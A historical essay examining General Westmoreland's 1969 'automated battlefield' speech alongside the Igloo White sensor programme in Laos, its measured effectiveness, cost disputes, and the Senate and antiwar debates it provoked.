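# Westmoreland's 1969 speech on the automated battlefield

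## What Westmoreland said in October 1969

On 14 October 1969 General William C. Westmoreland, Chief of Staff of the United States Army, gave a speech about how the Army would fight in the future. His host was the Association of the United States Army, a private body that brings soldiers together with the companies that equip them. Westmoreland said sensors would watch the whole combat area day and night. Computers would help interpret the signals, and artillery and aircraft would almost immediately strike whatever the sensors detected. He called this the automated battlefield and thought the Army could have it within ten years.

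Westmoreland (1914–2005) began as an artillery officer, fought in North Africa and Europe in the Second World War, and commanded US forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, as their number grew from about 16,000 to 535,000. His strategy was to wear down North Vietnam's army and its southern allies, the Viet Cong guerrillas, faster than they could replace their losses, and he relied heavily on artillery and air power. This strategy of attrition depended on bringing the enemy to battle, but the communist forces largely chose when to fight. In early 1968 they attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. American and South Vietnamese troops beat them back, but the scale of the attack shook public faith in Westmoreland's optimistic reports. Later that year he became Chief of Staff, the Army's most senior post, which he held until 1972.

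Politicians in Washington were arguing that October about how to leave Vietnam. Two days before the speech, the New York Times' *Give Nixon Time on War, Aiken Asks* (1969) reported that George Aiken, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted President Nixon to have more time to arrange an orderly withdrawal. On the day of the speech, Representative James Symington of Missouri said that most Americans, including the president, had replaced "victory" with "peace" as the goal. The Moratorium, a nationwide protest against the war, took place the next day, 15 October. In *The Cop-Out Moratorium*, Senator Strom Thurmond (1969) complained that most of the press had gone out of its way to make the protest look important.

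Westmoreland began by saying that society was questioning the Army's role more than ever and that every soldier in a leadership position was "on trial". He blamed "a pitiful few" for certain "serious incidents", which he did not name. At the same annual meeting, Army Secretary Stanley Resor told commanders to look for and remove conditions that could cause racial tension, according to a summary of a newspaper report in *Military Racial Policy*, part of an online collection on Black soldiers in Vietnam. Westmoreland went on to praise the military's cooperation with industry, labour, universities and science, and said he would keep to "purely military matters". He did not mention withdrawal, or point out the obvious appeal that week of a way of fighting that needed fewer soldiers.

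Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona gave the date of the speech in his introduction when he put the full text into the Congressional Record (1969) on 16 October. Goldwater had seen some of the new devices at work and told his colleagues that he was very enthusiastic about them. In November the North American Congress on Latin America, a research group critical of US policy, reprinted the Record's text as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*. The online archive of that reprint has sentences out of order and mixes in lines from neighbouring articles, so the Record is the safer text to quote. Few people in Congress took notice of the speech at first. The Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, reported that six months passed before anyone in Congress asked a critical question.

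### A giant short of eyes

Westmoreland based his case on a brief account of military history. He argued that since Napoleon, armies had learned to hit harder and move faster but had made far less progress in finding the enemy.

At Waterloo, more than 140,000 troops fought on less than three miles of front. They moved on foot and learned what little they knew about the enemy from cavalry, scouts and pickets (small forward guard posts). The First World War added the machine gun and massed artillery, but soldiers in trenches could hardly move, and observation from the air was primitive. Without mobility and information, Westmoreland said, the new firepower "served little purpose". In the Second World War, tanks and trucks restored movement, but the Army's methods of locating targets had changed little in a generation, even as the Navy developed sonar and the air forces worked on radar. In Vietnam,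 with helicopters, a division such as the 1st Cavalry covered hundreds of square miles instead of holding a line.

Westmoreland also traced the number of soldiers in a given stretch of front, which fell from war to war as armies gained mobility. He blamed poor intelligence for preventing a further fall by 1945, since a commander who does not know where the enemy is must keep troops everywhere the enemy might be. Much of the speech depends on this point, because it implies that better sensors would free those troops.

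The first American units in Vietnam had plenty of firepower and, thanks to helicopters, mobility, but they could not find an enemy who hid in dense jungle. "We were not quite a giant without eyes," Westmoreland said, but he thought the image had some truth in it. He claimed that his troops won whenever they met the enemy, but that too often the enemy had chosen when to fight or had slipped away after the first contact into the forest, over a border or into tunnels.

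The Army first responded by adding more people. From 1965 it brought in cavalry units, long-range patrol companies, special forces teams and a second airmobile division, and it increasingly used ordinary infantry to search for the enemy. When the enemy broke up into small groups, the Americans did the same. Meanwhile the Pentagon's director of research pressed scientists to develop a new family of sensors for the routes that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies into the south. The devices worked in tests, and in 1967 the planners decided to use them across the whole battlefield. Field experiments began in mid-1968. Westmoreland did not name Igloo White, the sensor system already running over Laos.

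He reported that the Army's ability to find the enemy had "improved materially" as a result, but gave no figures. He therefore based his forecast on a commander's impression of about a year of field use.

### Find, destroy, support

Army doctrine recognised five functions in land combat: mobility, firepower, command and control, intelligence, and support. Westmoreland said that in practice the Army had stressed the first three, which soldiers knew as "move, shoot, and communicate". He regrouped the functions into three, saying the Army must find the enemy, destroy the enemy, and support the forces that do both.

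Westmoreland used the label STANO, short for surveillance, target acquisition and night observation, for the work of finding the enemy. Large parts of the infantry, cavalry and aviation in Vietnam were already doing this work. He wanted aircraft, radars and unattended ground sensors to cover large areas continuously. An unattended ground sensor is a battery-powered device that soldiers or aircraft leave in place. It detects sound, ground vibration or other signs of people and vehicles and transmits a signal by radio.

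Westmoreland expected a better communications system to support commanders by letting them follow the whole battlefield down to the squad and platoon. Supply would rely more on aircraft, and some forces would receive their support by air, in some cases straight from bases in the United States. He also expected the Army to eliminate many of the support units between the base and the front.

Artillery, aircraft, armour and infantry had the task of destroying the enemy, and Westmoreland counted "fixing" as part of that task. To fix an enemy force is to hold it in place long enough to destroy it. Troops have traditionally done this by pinning the enemy down or blocking its escape while heavy weapons attack. Fixing had taken up a sizeable share of the Army's strength. Westmoreland said it would in future become "a problem primarily in time rather than space".

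Some arithmetic, which is not Westmoreland's, makes the phrase clearer. A soldier walking at 4 kilometres an hour covers about 67 metres a minute. If ten minutes pass between the last sighting and the first shell, he may be anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 670 metres and an area of 1.4 square kilometres. Troops around him can keep that circle small, and so can a shorter delay. Cutting the delay to thirty seconds, a factor of 20, reduces the radius to 33 metres and the area by a factor of 400. Continuous tracking also keeps the circle small, because the last sighting is always recent.

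Accuracy matters as much as tracking. Gunners often correct their aim after seeing where the first shells land, but by then the enemy has been warned and can scatter or take cover. Westmoreland assumed "first round kill probabilities approaching certainty". If tracking is continuous and the first shot almost never misses, the enemy has no time to escape, and there is little need for a blocking force. If either condition fails, troops are still needed to block the enemy's escape.

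Both conditions were forecasts. From Vietnam, Westmoreland could report that artillery and tactical aircraft inflicted over two-thirds of enemy casualties, and that fire could reach any part of the battlefield "within minutes". In the example above, a man could still walk a good distance in that time. Westmoreland's conclusion was more careful than his assumptions, since he said only that the need for large forces to fix the enemy physically would be "less important".

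### Machines and people in the system

The parts Westmoreland listed fit together in a fairly clear order, though he did not work through an example, such as thirty enemy soldiers walking down a forest trail at night.

Sensors beside the trail register the footsteps, and a radar or an aircraft may pick up the same group. A data link, which carries signals from one machine to another, sends the readings to a computer. In what Westmoreland called "computer assisted intelligence evaluation", the computer sorts and compares the reports and estimates the group's size and direction. The sensors keep tracking the column as it moves. Automated fire control then uses computers to work out the aiming and firing data and send it to the guns or aircraft, which fire. If some of the thirty survive, troops in helicopters can land ahead of them to block the trail, or drive them to where the next shells will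 do more damage.

In this sequence, machines watch, pass messages and calculate. People fly the helicopters and do the blocking. The word "assisted" implies that people also keep some part in the evaluation.

Westmoreland was vague about the decision to shoot, which comes between evaluation and fire. In his sentence on targeting, he did not assign it to anyone. He came closest in his summary, describing an Army built around an "integrated area control system" that "materially assists the tactical commander in making sound and timely decisions". This wording implies that the commander decides, with the system's help. Westmoreland never said in the speech that a machine would decide alone to kill, but he did not rule it out, and fire that follows detection almost instantly would leave a commander little time to think.

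He also did not say how anyone would know that the thirty walkers were soldiers, though soldiers and farmers cause much the same ground vibration. He foresaw battlefields "on which we can destroy anything we locate", and he spoke throughout of locating "the enemy", as if detecting people were the same as identifying them.

Westmoreland made his broadest remark about people just before his list of predictions. He said that machines were already saving manpower on the battlefield as they did in the factory, and that he was confident Americans would applaud developments that "replace wherever possible the man with the machine". In context, the phrase concerns the number of soldiers the Army must put in the field, and the comparison with the factory supports this reading, though the wording alone sets no limit. He did not discuss whether machines might also replace human judgement.

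Three passages in which Westmoreland spoke of a "continuing need" for people count against that remark. One, about the skilled and well-motivated individual soldier, is what a Chief of Staff would usually tell an audience of soldiers, and it commits him to little. The other two are more specific. He wanted highly mobile forces to "surround, canalize, block or otherwise maneuver" the enemy into the best target (to canalize a force is to push it into a narrow route), and he expected such forces to "assist in fixing and destroying" it. Troops would therefore still help to fix the enemy, even though he thought technology would shrink that job. His machines would most clearly replace soldiers in searching for the enemy, which had occupied so many of them in Vietnam.

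### Ten years

Westmoreland said that much of the equipment already existed. The Army was using or developing hundreds of systems for surveillance, target acquisition, night observation and information processing, from field computers to night-vision devices, but it had not yet joined them into one system. He had appointed Brigadier General Bill Fulton as systems manager on the Army Staff to coordinate that work, and he was setting up a test facility at Fort Hood in Texas.

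Westmoreland said armies had needed hundreds of years to reach the mobility of the armoured division, and a little over two decades more to reach the airmobile division. He said that "with cooperative effort, no more than 10 years" should separate the Army from the automated battlefield, which set a deadline of 1979.

Westmoreland said some would call the date unrealistic and point out that the infantry still bore the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam. He answered that "history tells another story". A few officers had foreseen the potential of tanks and helicopters from early examples, the British tanks at Cambrai in 1917 and the H-34 helicopter of the 1950s. He named the tank theorists J. F. C. Fuller of Britain and Heinz Guderian of Germany, and three American generals, Howze, Wheeler and Bunker, who had planned for air mobility before suitable helicopters existed. He believed the early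 sensors in Vietnam were similar evidence that an automated battlefield was coming.

This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a technology because its first versions are clumsy, but it is weaker as support for the forecast. Westmoreland picked two machines that had succeeded and did not discuss any that had disappointed their supporters. His tank example also fits badly with a ten-year deadline, since the German armoured campaigns began in 1939, twenty-two years after Cambrai. And after more than a year of field use in Vietnam, the sensors had not yet relieved the infantry, whose work he expected them to reduce.

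The deadline depended on the "cooperative effort", and Westmoreland told the suppliers in his audience that the Army could not succeed without scientific and engineering support from industry as well as from the military. Goldwater was enthusiastic, but he told the Senate two days later that some of the new developments in ground warfare were not far enough along to include in that year's defence authorisation.

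## How the sensor system over Laos worked

The sensors that Westmoreland praised in 1969 came out of a 1966 plan for a barrier across Vietnam and Laos. In January of that year Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time, suggested 160 miles of minefields, barbed wire and strong points. North Vietnam was sending troops and supplies south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through Laos, and American bombing of the north had not stopped them. Fisher argued that if a barrier could stop them, the bombing could end. The idea reached Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, but Westmoreland and the other senior commanders in the Pacific opposed it (Correll 2004, *Igloo White*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the barrier would need six or seven divisions and up to four years.

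McNamara asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did defence studies, to look into the idea over the summer anyway. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) set out their plan for Laos, which did without most of the ground troops. Small mines would close the footpaths. Acoustic detectors would sit every mile or so along the truck roads, patrol aircraft would listen to them day and night, and strike aircraft would respond with cluster bombs. Seymour Deitchman, who was working with the Jasons that summer, recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five of them devised the basic scheme in a single afternoon.

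The plan called for 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs and 1,600 acoustic sensors a month, at about $800 million a year. Deitchman and colleagues expected the North Vietnamese to find countermeasures to the first version, perhaps within a few months, including false signals to fool the sensors or lure aircraft into ambushes. They also warned that the Americans would have trouble telling whether the barrier worked, because supplies already on the way south would hide even a complete success for some time.

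In mid-September 1966 McNamara gave the job to a task force under Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, which had the deliberately dull name Defense Communications Planning Group. According to Gatlin's *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (1968), the group planned a ground barrier just below the demilitarised zone between North and South Vietnam and a connected, air-supported system in Laos. The barrier soon became known as the McNamara Line, and the system in Laos took the name Igloo White in June 1968.

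After a meeting with Starbird, Westmoreland called the barrier "a noble idea" but thought it "highly theoretical". In a later memoir, which Correll quoted, he wrote that any fence, even an electronic one, needed soldiers ready to fire on whoever crossed it, which might tie down a battalion every mile or so. By October 1969 he expected sensors to free troops. The two views are compatible only if fast, accurate fire can replace those battalions.

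Between the two, in January 1968, North Vietnamese troops besieged Khe Sanh, a Marine base near the Laotian border. Westmoreland's command had the sensors meant for the footpaths in Laos dropped around the base instead, according to *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems*, a 1971 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. In its own evaluation, the command called the sensors "instrumental" in directing the air and artillery strikes that broke the siege. The command was not a neutral judge, but even the Marines, who disliked the barrier, found the sensors very effective. However, American bombs and shells set off so many sensors that the analysts could not log all the signals.

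In April 1968 the Pentagon told Starbird's group to support sensors in a wide range of operations inside South Vietnam. The McNamara Line never recovered from the diversion of its equipment, and the Pentagon cancelled it in March 1969. Igloo White continued under the Air Force, which had been among the barrier's strongest opponents.

### A convoy on the trail

In *Igloo White* (1970), the Air Force historian Major Philip Caine described the system as it stood in the months around Westmoreland's speech. He reported that by then the mines had proved relatively ineffective and the sensors had become the main point of the programme.

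A committee at Task Force Alpha, the Air Force unit that ran Igloo White from Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, met daily to choose where to place sensors along the roads in Laos that trucks used after leaving their hidden parks at night. The American ambassador to Laos had to approve each string of sensors. An F-4 fighter then flew straight and level along the road at 550 knots and dropped five or six sensors, so that at least three would survive. A camera on the aircraft photographed the ground at the moment of release, and staff used the picture to work out each sensor's position to within about 40 to 60 metres.

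The most common sensor was a seismic detector 31 inches long, which buried itself on landing and left an antenna above ground that looked like vegetation. Others were microphones that hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. When trucks passed a sensor, it transmitted its identification code. The signal was too weak to reach Thailand, so an EC-121, a converted airliner with a crew of 15 to 22, picked it up and relayed it to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom.

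There, two IBM 360-65 computers match the codes to places on the map and count the activations. A screen shows new counts every minute, and a printer produces a sheet every five minutes showing the last forty minutes of activity. An audio specialist listens to the sound and enters T in the computer for a truck, A for an aircraft, or V for voices.

An analyst called the ground surveillance monitor then reads the sheet. In an invented example, three successive sensors, 500 metres apart, register movement at 9.00, 9.02 and 9.04. Something is moving at 15 kilometres an hour, which suggests vehicles. The strength and duration of the signals help the monitor estimate how many there are. He also draws on what he knows of the road and the quirks of individual sensors. He decides whether this is a convoy and whether to report it.

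His report went by radio to a command aircraft, where air controllers decided whether to send anyone. According to GAO, they normally sent a forward air controller, an airman who looked for the trucks himself and then directed the attack. The strike crew made the final judgement on aiming and weapon release. With luck, aircraft could be overhead within five minutes of a call.

Machines in this chain detected, relayed, counted and displayed the signals, while people worked out what they meant, confirmed it and chose to attack. Westmoreland's phrase "computer assisted intelligence evaluation" describes the centre at Nakhon Phanom rather well, but his "integrated area control system" does not. The Air Force had already tried something like the latter from late 1968 until April 1969, when Task Force Alpha both read the sensors and directed strike aircraft over part of Laos. Caine called the arrangement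 generally satisfactory, but commanders decided that the two jobs did not need to be in the same place and returned control of the aircraft to the normal channels. That was closer to the original plan. According to Gatlin, Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, had officially conceived of the system in 1967 as a source of intelligence, not as a body that would direct strikes.

Westmoreland also spoke during a slow season for the system. Rain and bombing had made most of the roads impassable, and in June the Air Force had suspended its sensor-guided night strikes for lack of targets. It resumed in November with a more ambitious effort.

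### Bombing a prediction

The new operation, Commando Bolt, came closest to the battlefield Westmoreland described in his speech. Its team sat on a balcony above the control room at Nakhon Phanom. A fighter pilot and an intelligence officer each had a screen, and when sensors began to register, they discussed whether the signals were real. They could compare the signals with those from other sensors or ask an audio specialist to listen. If they agreed that the signals were real, they called up a map on which a "worm" moved along the road at the trucks' calculated speed. The computer kept updating the convoy's expected arrival time at each of several preselected points.

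The officers might then call for a strike on one of these points at 36 minutes past the hour. F-4s found the spot with LORAN, a radio navigation system, and could bomb through cloud or darkness without anyone seeing a truck. In such strikes, the equipment had taken over the forward air controller's search and much of the timing, but two officers still decided whether there was a target and where to hit it.

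Commando Bolt aircraft could not hit a moving truck precisely, although Westmoreland had assumed that the first shot would almost never miss. The sensors' own positions were uncertain by up to 60 metres. The screens showed new activations only once a minute, and in that time a truck travelling at 15 kilometres an hour would cover 250 metres, or the driver might slow down or stop. "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground," Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971. To make up for the poor aim, the aircraft generally dropped cluster bombs over an area about 3,000 feet long and extending 1,100 feet to either side of the target, or some 0.6 square kilometres.

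Artillery in South Vietnam had a similar problem. A smaller, mobile version of the Nakhon Phanom centre passed sensor reports to Army gunners in less than a minute, about as fast as Westmoreland could have hoped. The 25th Infantry Division fired on roughly 68 percent of the reports it received between March and June 1969, using about 13 rounds per target. The gunners aimed in advance at places where they expected movement. They could use the sensors to decide when to fire, but the Army was not using them to correct the aim or assess the results.

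### Where the chain broke

Some failures began at the sensor. Wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals shook the ground, and frogs were a particular nuisance, according to Correll. Batteries ran down after a few weeks, so aircraft had to keep replacing the strings. In October 1968 the Air Force placed 69 "long life" sensors in southern North Vietnam, and most of them lasted less than a month. Sensors that outlived their expected span also caused problems because they kept occupying radio channels that newer ones needed.

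The radio link at first lost between 40 and 60 percent of the data, but by early 1969 the Air Force had cut the loss to about 17 percent. Some of the interference came from American aircraft that were jamming enemy radar to protect B-52 bombers. This jamming caused several puzzling lulls in the data from the trail in 1968.

The North Vietnamese did much of what the Jasons had predicted. They destroyed sensors and tried to set off false reports. They drove animals down the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees, presumably to confuse the "people sniffers", devices that chemically detected human sweat and urine. Even at the height of the bombing, they added one or two miles of road a day, and Igloo White could not detect traffic on roads without sensors. In 1972, North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam after travelling the whole length of the trail undetected. The most likely explanation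 is a gap in sensor coverage, since tanks are much louder than people on foot.

Matching aircraft to truck traffic was also difficult. On some nights trucks moved through the Commando Bolt sensor strings when no aircraft were free, and on others aircraft circled above an empty road. Caine thought the sensors were good enough to predict a convoy's movements over the next few minutes, but not several hours or several miles in advance.

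After a strike, crews often could not tell what they had hit. By mid-January 1970, the results of 64 percent of the fast jets' Commando Bolt strikes had gone unobserved, mostly because of weather. On the night of 11 January, crews made 23 attacks and reported four fires and one silenced anti-aircraft gun. Later photographs indicated 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing confirmed that the night's attacks had destroyed them.

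In January 1970, three months after Westmoreland forecast a battlefield run through computers, the most advanced example of one was being scaled back to save money. Task Force Alpha decided to give up one of its two computers by July, as part of a package that would save about $4 million a year. It was also considering replacing the whole centre with a mobile one.

### Counting trucks

The sensors seem to have counted accurately where they were in place. Seventh Air Force analysts compared the monitors' estimates with what forward air controllers saw, and in November 1969 they reported that the two matched closely, though the estimates tended slightly to overcount large convoys. The Air Force was checking its own system, but its method was reasonable because the controllers' sightings provided a second source.

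Destroying the trucks was harder, and so was counting the ones destroyed. Seventh Air Force claimed 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,000 in 1970–71. It did not publish how many of these were due to the sensors. Caine reported that sensor information had played some part in about a quarter of the 1968–69 total. The AC-130 gunship, the war's most effective aircraft for destroying trucks, carried its own detectors and usually found its own targets.

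Strikes on moving trucks often produced little confirmed damage. Between October 1970 and April 1971, aircrews reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 such strikes, according to a wartime history from Project CHECO (2020), the Air Force's programme for recording its operations in Southeast Asia. That is one truck for every seven to eight strikes. The crews also reported 1,460 secondary explosions and fires, some of which may have been trucks.

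Outsiders doubted the seasonal totals. Senate staff pointed out in April 1971 that the latest total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency, which had agents on the other side, and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut the pilots' claims by 75 percent. Applied to the three seasonal totals, that would leave 1,500, 2,500 and 5,000 trucks. Correll called the discount arbitrary, and it was a rule of thumb not based on a count of wrecks.

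The Air Force's own figures also give some reason to doubt that 6,000 trucks were destroyed or damaged in the 1968–69 campaign. It estimated that there were about 1,300 trucks in Laos during that campaign, less than a quarter of that total. The total could still be right if the North Vietnamese had enough imports and mechanics to keep replacing and repairing trucks, and a truck damaged twice would count twice.

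Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later found that the number of trucks North Vietnam received from its allies roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed in Laos. Mark did not think this proved the claims, only that they should not be dismissed out of hand. His comparison weakens the objection about the size of the fleet, because a country that keeps importing trucks can lose more than it owns at any one time. But some of the imports may have replaced trucks that wore out on bad roads, or enlarged the fleet, rather than replacing trucks lost to bombs. The claims were probably too high, but nobody has shown by how much.

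Measuring the supplies that got through might have been a better test of the bombing than counting wrecks. The Air Force estimated that 29 tons a day reached the far end of the Laotian road system in November 1968 and 12 tons a day a year later. But these estimates relied partly on the sensors, so they could leave out traffic on roads without sensors and overstate the bombing's success.

GAO concluded in 1971 that it was not feasible to evaluate the sensors' effectiveness objectively. Someone had to inspect the area almost immediately after a strike to confirm its results, but bad weather, a shortage of troops or the danger of sending them often made this impossible. The auditors thought sensors had probably saved American lives, destroyed enemy supplies and reduced the number of troops that some missions needed, but they could not quantify these effects.

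The sensors were getting cheaper to use. In 1968 a hand-placed seismic detector cost $1,165 and lasted 45 days, or about $26 a day. An improved model of 1969–70 cost $825 and lasted 60 days, or about $14 a day. The daily cost fell by 47 percent because the price dropped by 29 percent and each sensor lasted a third longer. The daily cost of the air-dropped seismic type had fallen by half, to $16.10, so a string of six cost about $97 a day, excluding the aircraft that dropped it, the relay plane and the centre in Thailand. The cost per destroyed truck can't be calculated from these figures alone, because it also depends on the number of trucks destroyed, which nobody could agree on.

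Westmoreland had hoped that sensors would save manpower. They had apparently helped commanders make better use of the people they had in combat areas, but GAO auditors found no indication that the devices would reduce the number of people the armed services needed overall.

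## What Congress, critics and the Army made of the forecast

GAO carried out its 1971 audit at the request of Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, a Democrat and a persistent critic of Pentagon spending. Proxmire first attacked the sensor programme in the Senate on 6 July 1970, almost nine months after Westmoreland's speech. He called it the electronic battlefield, the usual name in Congress and the press. People used that name for both the sensors in Southeast Asia and the Army's future plans, which later caused a good deal of confusion.

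The defence industry had moved much faster. In early January 1970 more than 800 contractors filled an auditorium at the National Bureau of Standards for a classified briefing on the programme's future, and the organisers turned away nearly twice that number. The trade magazine Product Engineering reported this in February. Proxmire later put the article into the Congressional Record's *Proceedings and Debates of the 91st Congress, Second Session* (1970), along with one from Business Week. Both magazines quoted Westmoreland and named dozens of companies with contracts, including Otis Elevator, which was working on control centres.

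Both also quoted Lieutenant General George Boylan of the Air Force, who warned that the military's capacity to collect information was growing faster than "our ability to reduce it to usable intelligence". Boylan expected an army to have more reports than it could read, a different problem from the inability to find the enemy that Westmoreland had described.

Product Engineering mentioned a few unnamed critics in Congress who were already complaining in February that most sensors could not tell friend from foe. That is earlier than the Oregon Daily Emerald's account of six months of silence would suggest, but Proxmire was the first public critic. His speech followed the magazine closely, and his sentence about mines wiping out whole villages repeats it almost word for word.

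### Proxmire and Goldwater

Senator Goldwater replied the next day, while arguing for an amendment to abolish the draft. He used Westmoreland's hope of saving manpower to argue for a volunteer force, saying that the country could move to one partly because the Army, "the great user of men", was depending on the electronic battlefield.

Goldwater also complained that the subject was too highly classified even for hearings in the Armed Services Committee, and that Proxmire had "sprung it". Newspapers took this to mean that Proxmire had leaked a secret. On 13 July Proxmire answered that he refused to accept classified documents and had used only published sources. The first of these was Westmoreland's speech, which Goldwater had put into the Record.

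On funding, Proxmire complained that Congress had never specifically authorised the programme, which did not appear as a separate item in the defence bill. He called this a "foot-in-the-door technique". But he allowed that the system might prove useful and "may modernize warfare".

Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, promised him answers. A subcommittee under Howard Cannon of Nevada, with Goldwater and Daniel Inouye of Hawaii as its other members, met in closed session on 18, 19 and 24 November 1970. The committee published the record as *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971). According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, officers laid sensors on the table, and the sensors beeped in response to the disturbance in the room. Before the first witness spoke, Goldwater said the system might be "one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder".

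Proxmire had said that the electronics were extremely vulnerable to rough treatment. The officers answered mostly with stories from combat. General Ellis Williamson recalled a base where sensors had given early warning of an attack, and where even the cooks helped to kill 78 of the enemy in one night. Such stories show that the sensors sometimes worked well, but not how often they failed.

A few months later, GAO reported that engineers had designed the newest sensors to survive harder landings and more heat and damp. Officials told the auditors that disabling one generally took a direct artillery hit. But the planners had designed the equipment only for conditions in Southeast Asia, which helped them cut development from about six years to between 15 and 21 months. An army that wanted to fight this way in Europe would have to repeat some of the development work. Major General John Deane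 told the senators, for example, that seismic sensors would perform poorly in parts of England, where chalk lies just below the surface.

Proxmire also asked whether the government would use the devices at home and threaten privacy. The officers said the Border Patrol already had thermal devices for spotting people crossing the border. GAO thought the sensors had limited value for the police because they were bulky, expensive and suited to places where any movement counted as suspicious. A 1968 act restricted the trade in devices for secret interception but did not stop manufacturers from selling sensors to the police. Proxmire's worry was therefore reasonable, although it applied better to smaller and cheaper sensors than to those of 1970.

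### Soldiers or woodcutters

Proxmire said in July that "one of the biggest problems" was that the sensors could not distinguish soldiers from women and children. The Army knew this before Westmoreland's speech, which did not mention the problem. Two months earlier, in Army magazine in August 1969, Lieutenant General Harry Kinnard, who had taken the 1st Cavalry Division to Vietnam, wrote that equipment could reveal the presence of people, "but it cannot tell us which side they are on". He thought only human sources could reveal intentions, and he regretted the shortage of interrogators who spoke Vietnamese well enough.

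Deane, who by November 1970 headed the planning group that Starbird had once run, admitted that the devices could not distinguish a squad of troops from a group of woodcutters on a trail (Hoveman, 1972, *Computers wage remote control war*). He told the senators that a microphone might pick up a conversation in which the speakers revealed who they were, but that otherwise a commander had to know where his own forces were and use his judgement. Deane said of the commanders he had known that "if they had doubts, they would not fire".

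This gives the decision to a person more clearly than anything in Westmoreland's speech, but it is a rather weak safeguard for civilians. Knowing where his own troops are helps a commander avoid shelling them, but it does not help him recognise a civilian such as a woodcutter. Deane's rule also works only if the commander has doubts. GAO described the sensors as suited mainly to areas where any movement was "considered evidence of unfriendly activity", and a commander there might have no doubts.

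Deane's answer also does not cover the mines, because a commander could decide where to drop them but nobody decided whether to spare a person who stepped on one a week later. Proxmire was referring to these mines when he spoke of whole villages. They were small explosive devices that aircraft scattered over wide areas, and they killed whoever came near them.

The subcommittee's director of investigations, Ben Gilleas, asked Major Jerry Hudson whether false alarms had caused much trouble. Hudson said they had, for the people interpreting the signals, but that the military no longer used the term: "That is now a non targetable activation." The new phrase is defensible, since "false alarm" suggests a fault and a sensor that picks up a buffalo has worked correctly. But the phrase covers wind, animals and farmers, so records that used it would not show how often the system had mistaken one thing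 for another.

### What the programme cost

Between November 1969 and 1971 officials, senators and journalists gave at least five figures for the cost. They were adding up different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $1.535 billion | DMS, an industry news service | Research and purchases identified with the planning group, fiscal years 1967–70 |
| About $1.6 billion | GAO | The planning group's sensors and related munitions for Southeast Asia, 1967–71, including operating costs but not military pay |
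| $1.685 billion | Stennis | Probably much the same programme |
| Over $2 billion | Proxmire, following the business press | Projects spread through the budgets of all three services |
| $3.25 billion | The Senate subcommittee | Money appropriated, some of it not yet spent |

DMS thought its own total was low, because the services had also bought ammunition for the programme out of their ordinary budgets. It calculated that more than half of the money for the programme's first three years, up to 1969, had gone on ammunition, including mines, small bombs and laser-guided bombs, and perhaps 20 to 40 per cent on electronic sensors.

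The gap between $1.6 billion and $3.25 billion is harder to explain. When GAO sent Proxmire its report, it noted that he had used the larger figure in March 1971 and listed what its own figure left out, including night-vision equipment and new computer systems for artillery, air defence and command. These omissions probably account for much of the difference, since the subcommittee was looking at the electronic battlefield in the broad sense. Unspent money is a less likely explanation because both figures included it. GAO counted the whole appropriation for 1971.

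Business Week had estimated that the full system might cost $20 billion over ten years. The Army called this "without credence" but offered no overall estimate. In 1971 the services told GAO that they had not decided how many future sensors they needed and had no estimates for buying them beyond the next year's budget. Without those figures, nobody could have reliably priced the Army that Westmoreland had promised would exist by 1979.

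GAO also tried to clear up the meaning of "electronic battlefield". It said people had used the term for the sensor programme in Southeast Asia and had confused that programme with the Integrated Battlefield Control System, the Army's concept for a future force built around linked sensors, communications, data processing and fire direction. The sensor programme was already in use, though its cost was disputed. GAO's description of the future system repeats the summary of Westmoreland's speech almost word for word, so the speech, or the staff work behind it, had become the Army's official aim.

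The difference between the sensors used in Asia and the system the Army had not yet designed weakens some arguments on both sides. Goldwater argued that the electronic battlefield made a volunteer army possible, but only the sensors were in use, and they did not do most of what a smaller army would need. Proxmire's $2 billion had mostly paid for the war in Asia, while the $20 billion he feared was for the future system.

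### The antiwar reading

By early 1972 opponents of the war were quoting Westmoreland as evidence of what the government was already doing. NARMIC, a Quaker research group, issued a report and slideshow arguing that American troops could go home because sensors, computers and bombers were taking their place. Describing the report in a student newspaper, Hoveman quoted Westmoreland's line about battlefields "on which we can destroy anything we locate". He also quoted Williamson's remark that the Army could often fight a major battle without sending its men into danger.

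NARMIC and Goldwater agreed that the technology's main effect would be to let the government fight without draftees. Goldwater welcomed this, but NARMIC feared it would let the government fight a large war without the public's consent, or even its knowledge.

That argument does not depend on weapons being fully automatic, but Hoveman described the system as if it were, with computers that "automatically direct bombers". He had some basis for this, since Brigadier General Evans had told the senators that an F-4's computer released the bombs at the right moment. But by then officers in Thailand had judged the signals and chosen where to attack.

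Westmoreland's phrase and the idea behind it spread through campus papers and pamphlets that year. The Harvard Crimson's *A Shopper's Guide to Space Age Weapons* traced the programme to local contractors and said that MITRE, an engineering company that had grown out of MIT, provided "the brains". *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972) blamed the Jasons for developing "automated warfare". The system also had defenders on campus. The head of an officer-training programme told the Michigan Daily (1972) that sensors had reduced American casualties and were necessary because politicians had restricted the ground war.

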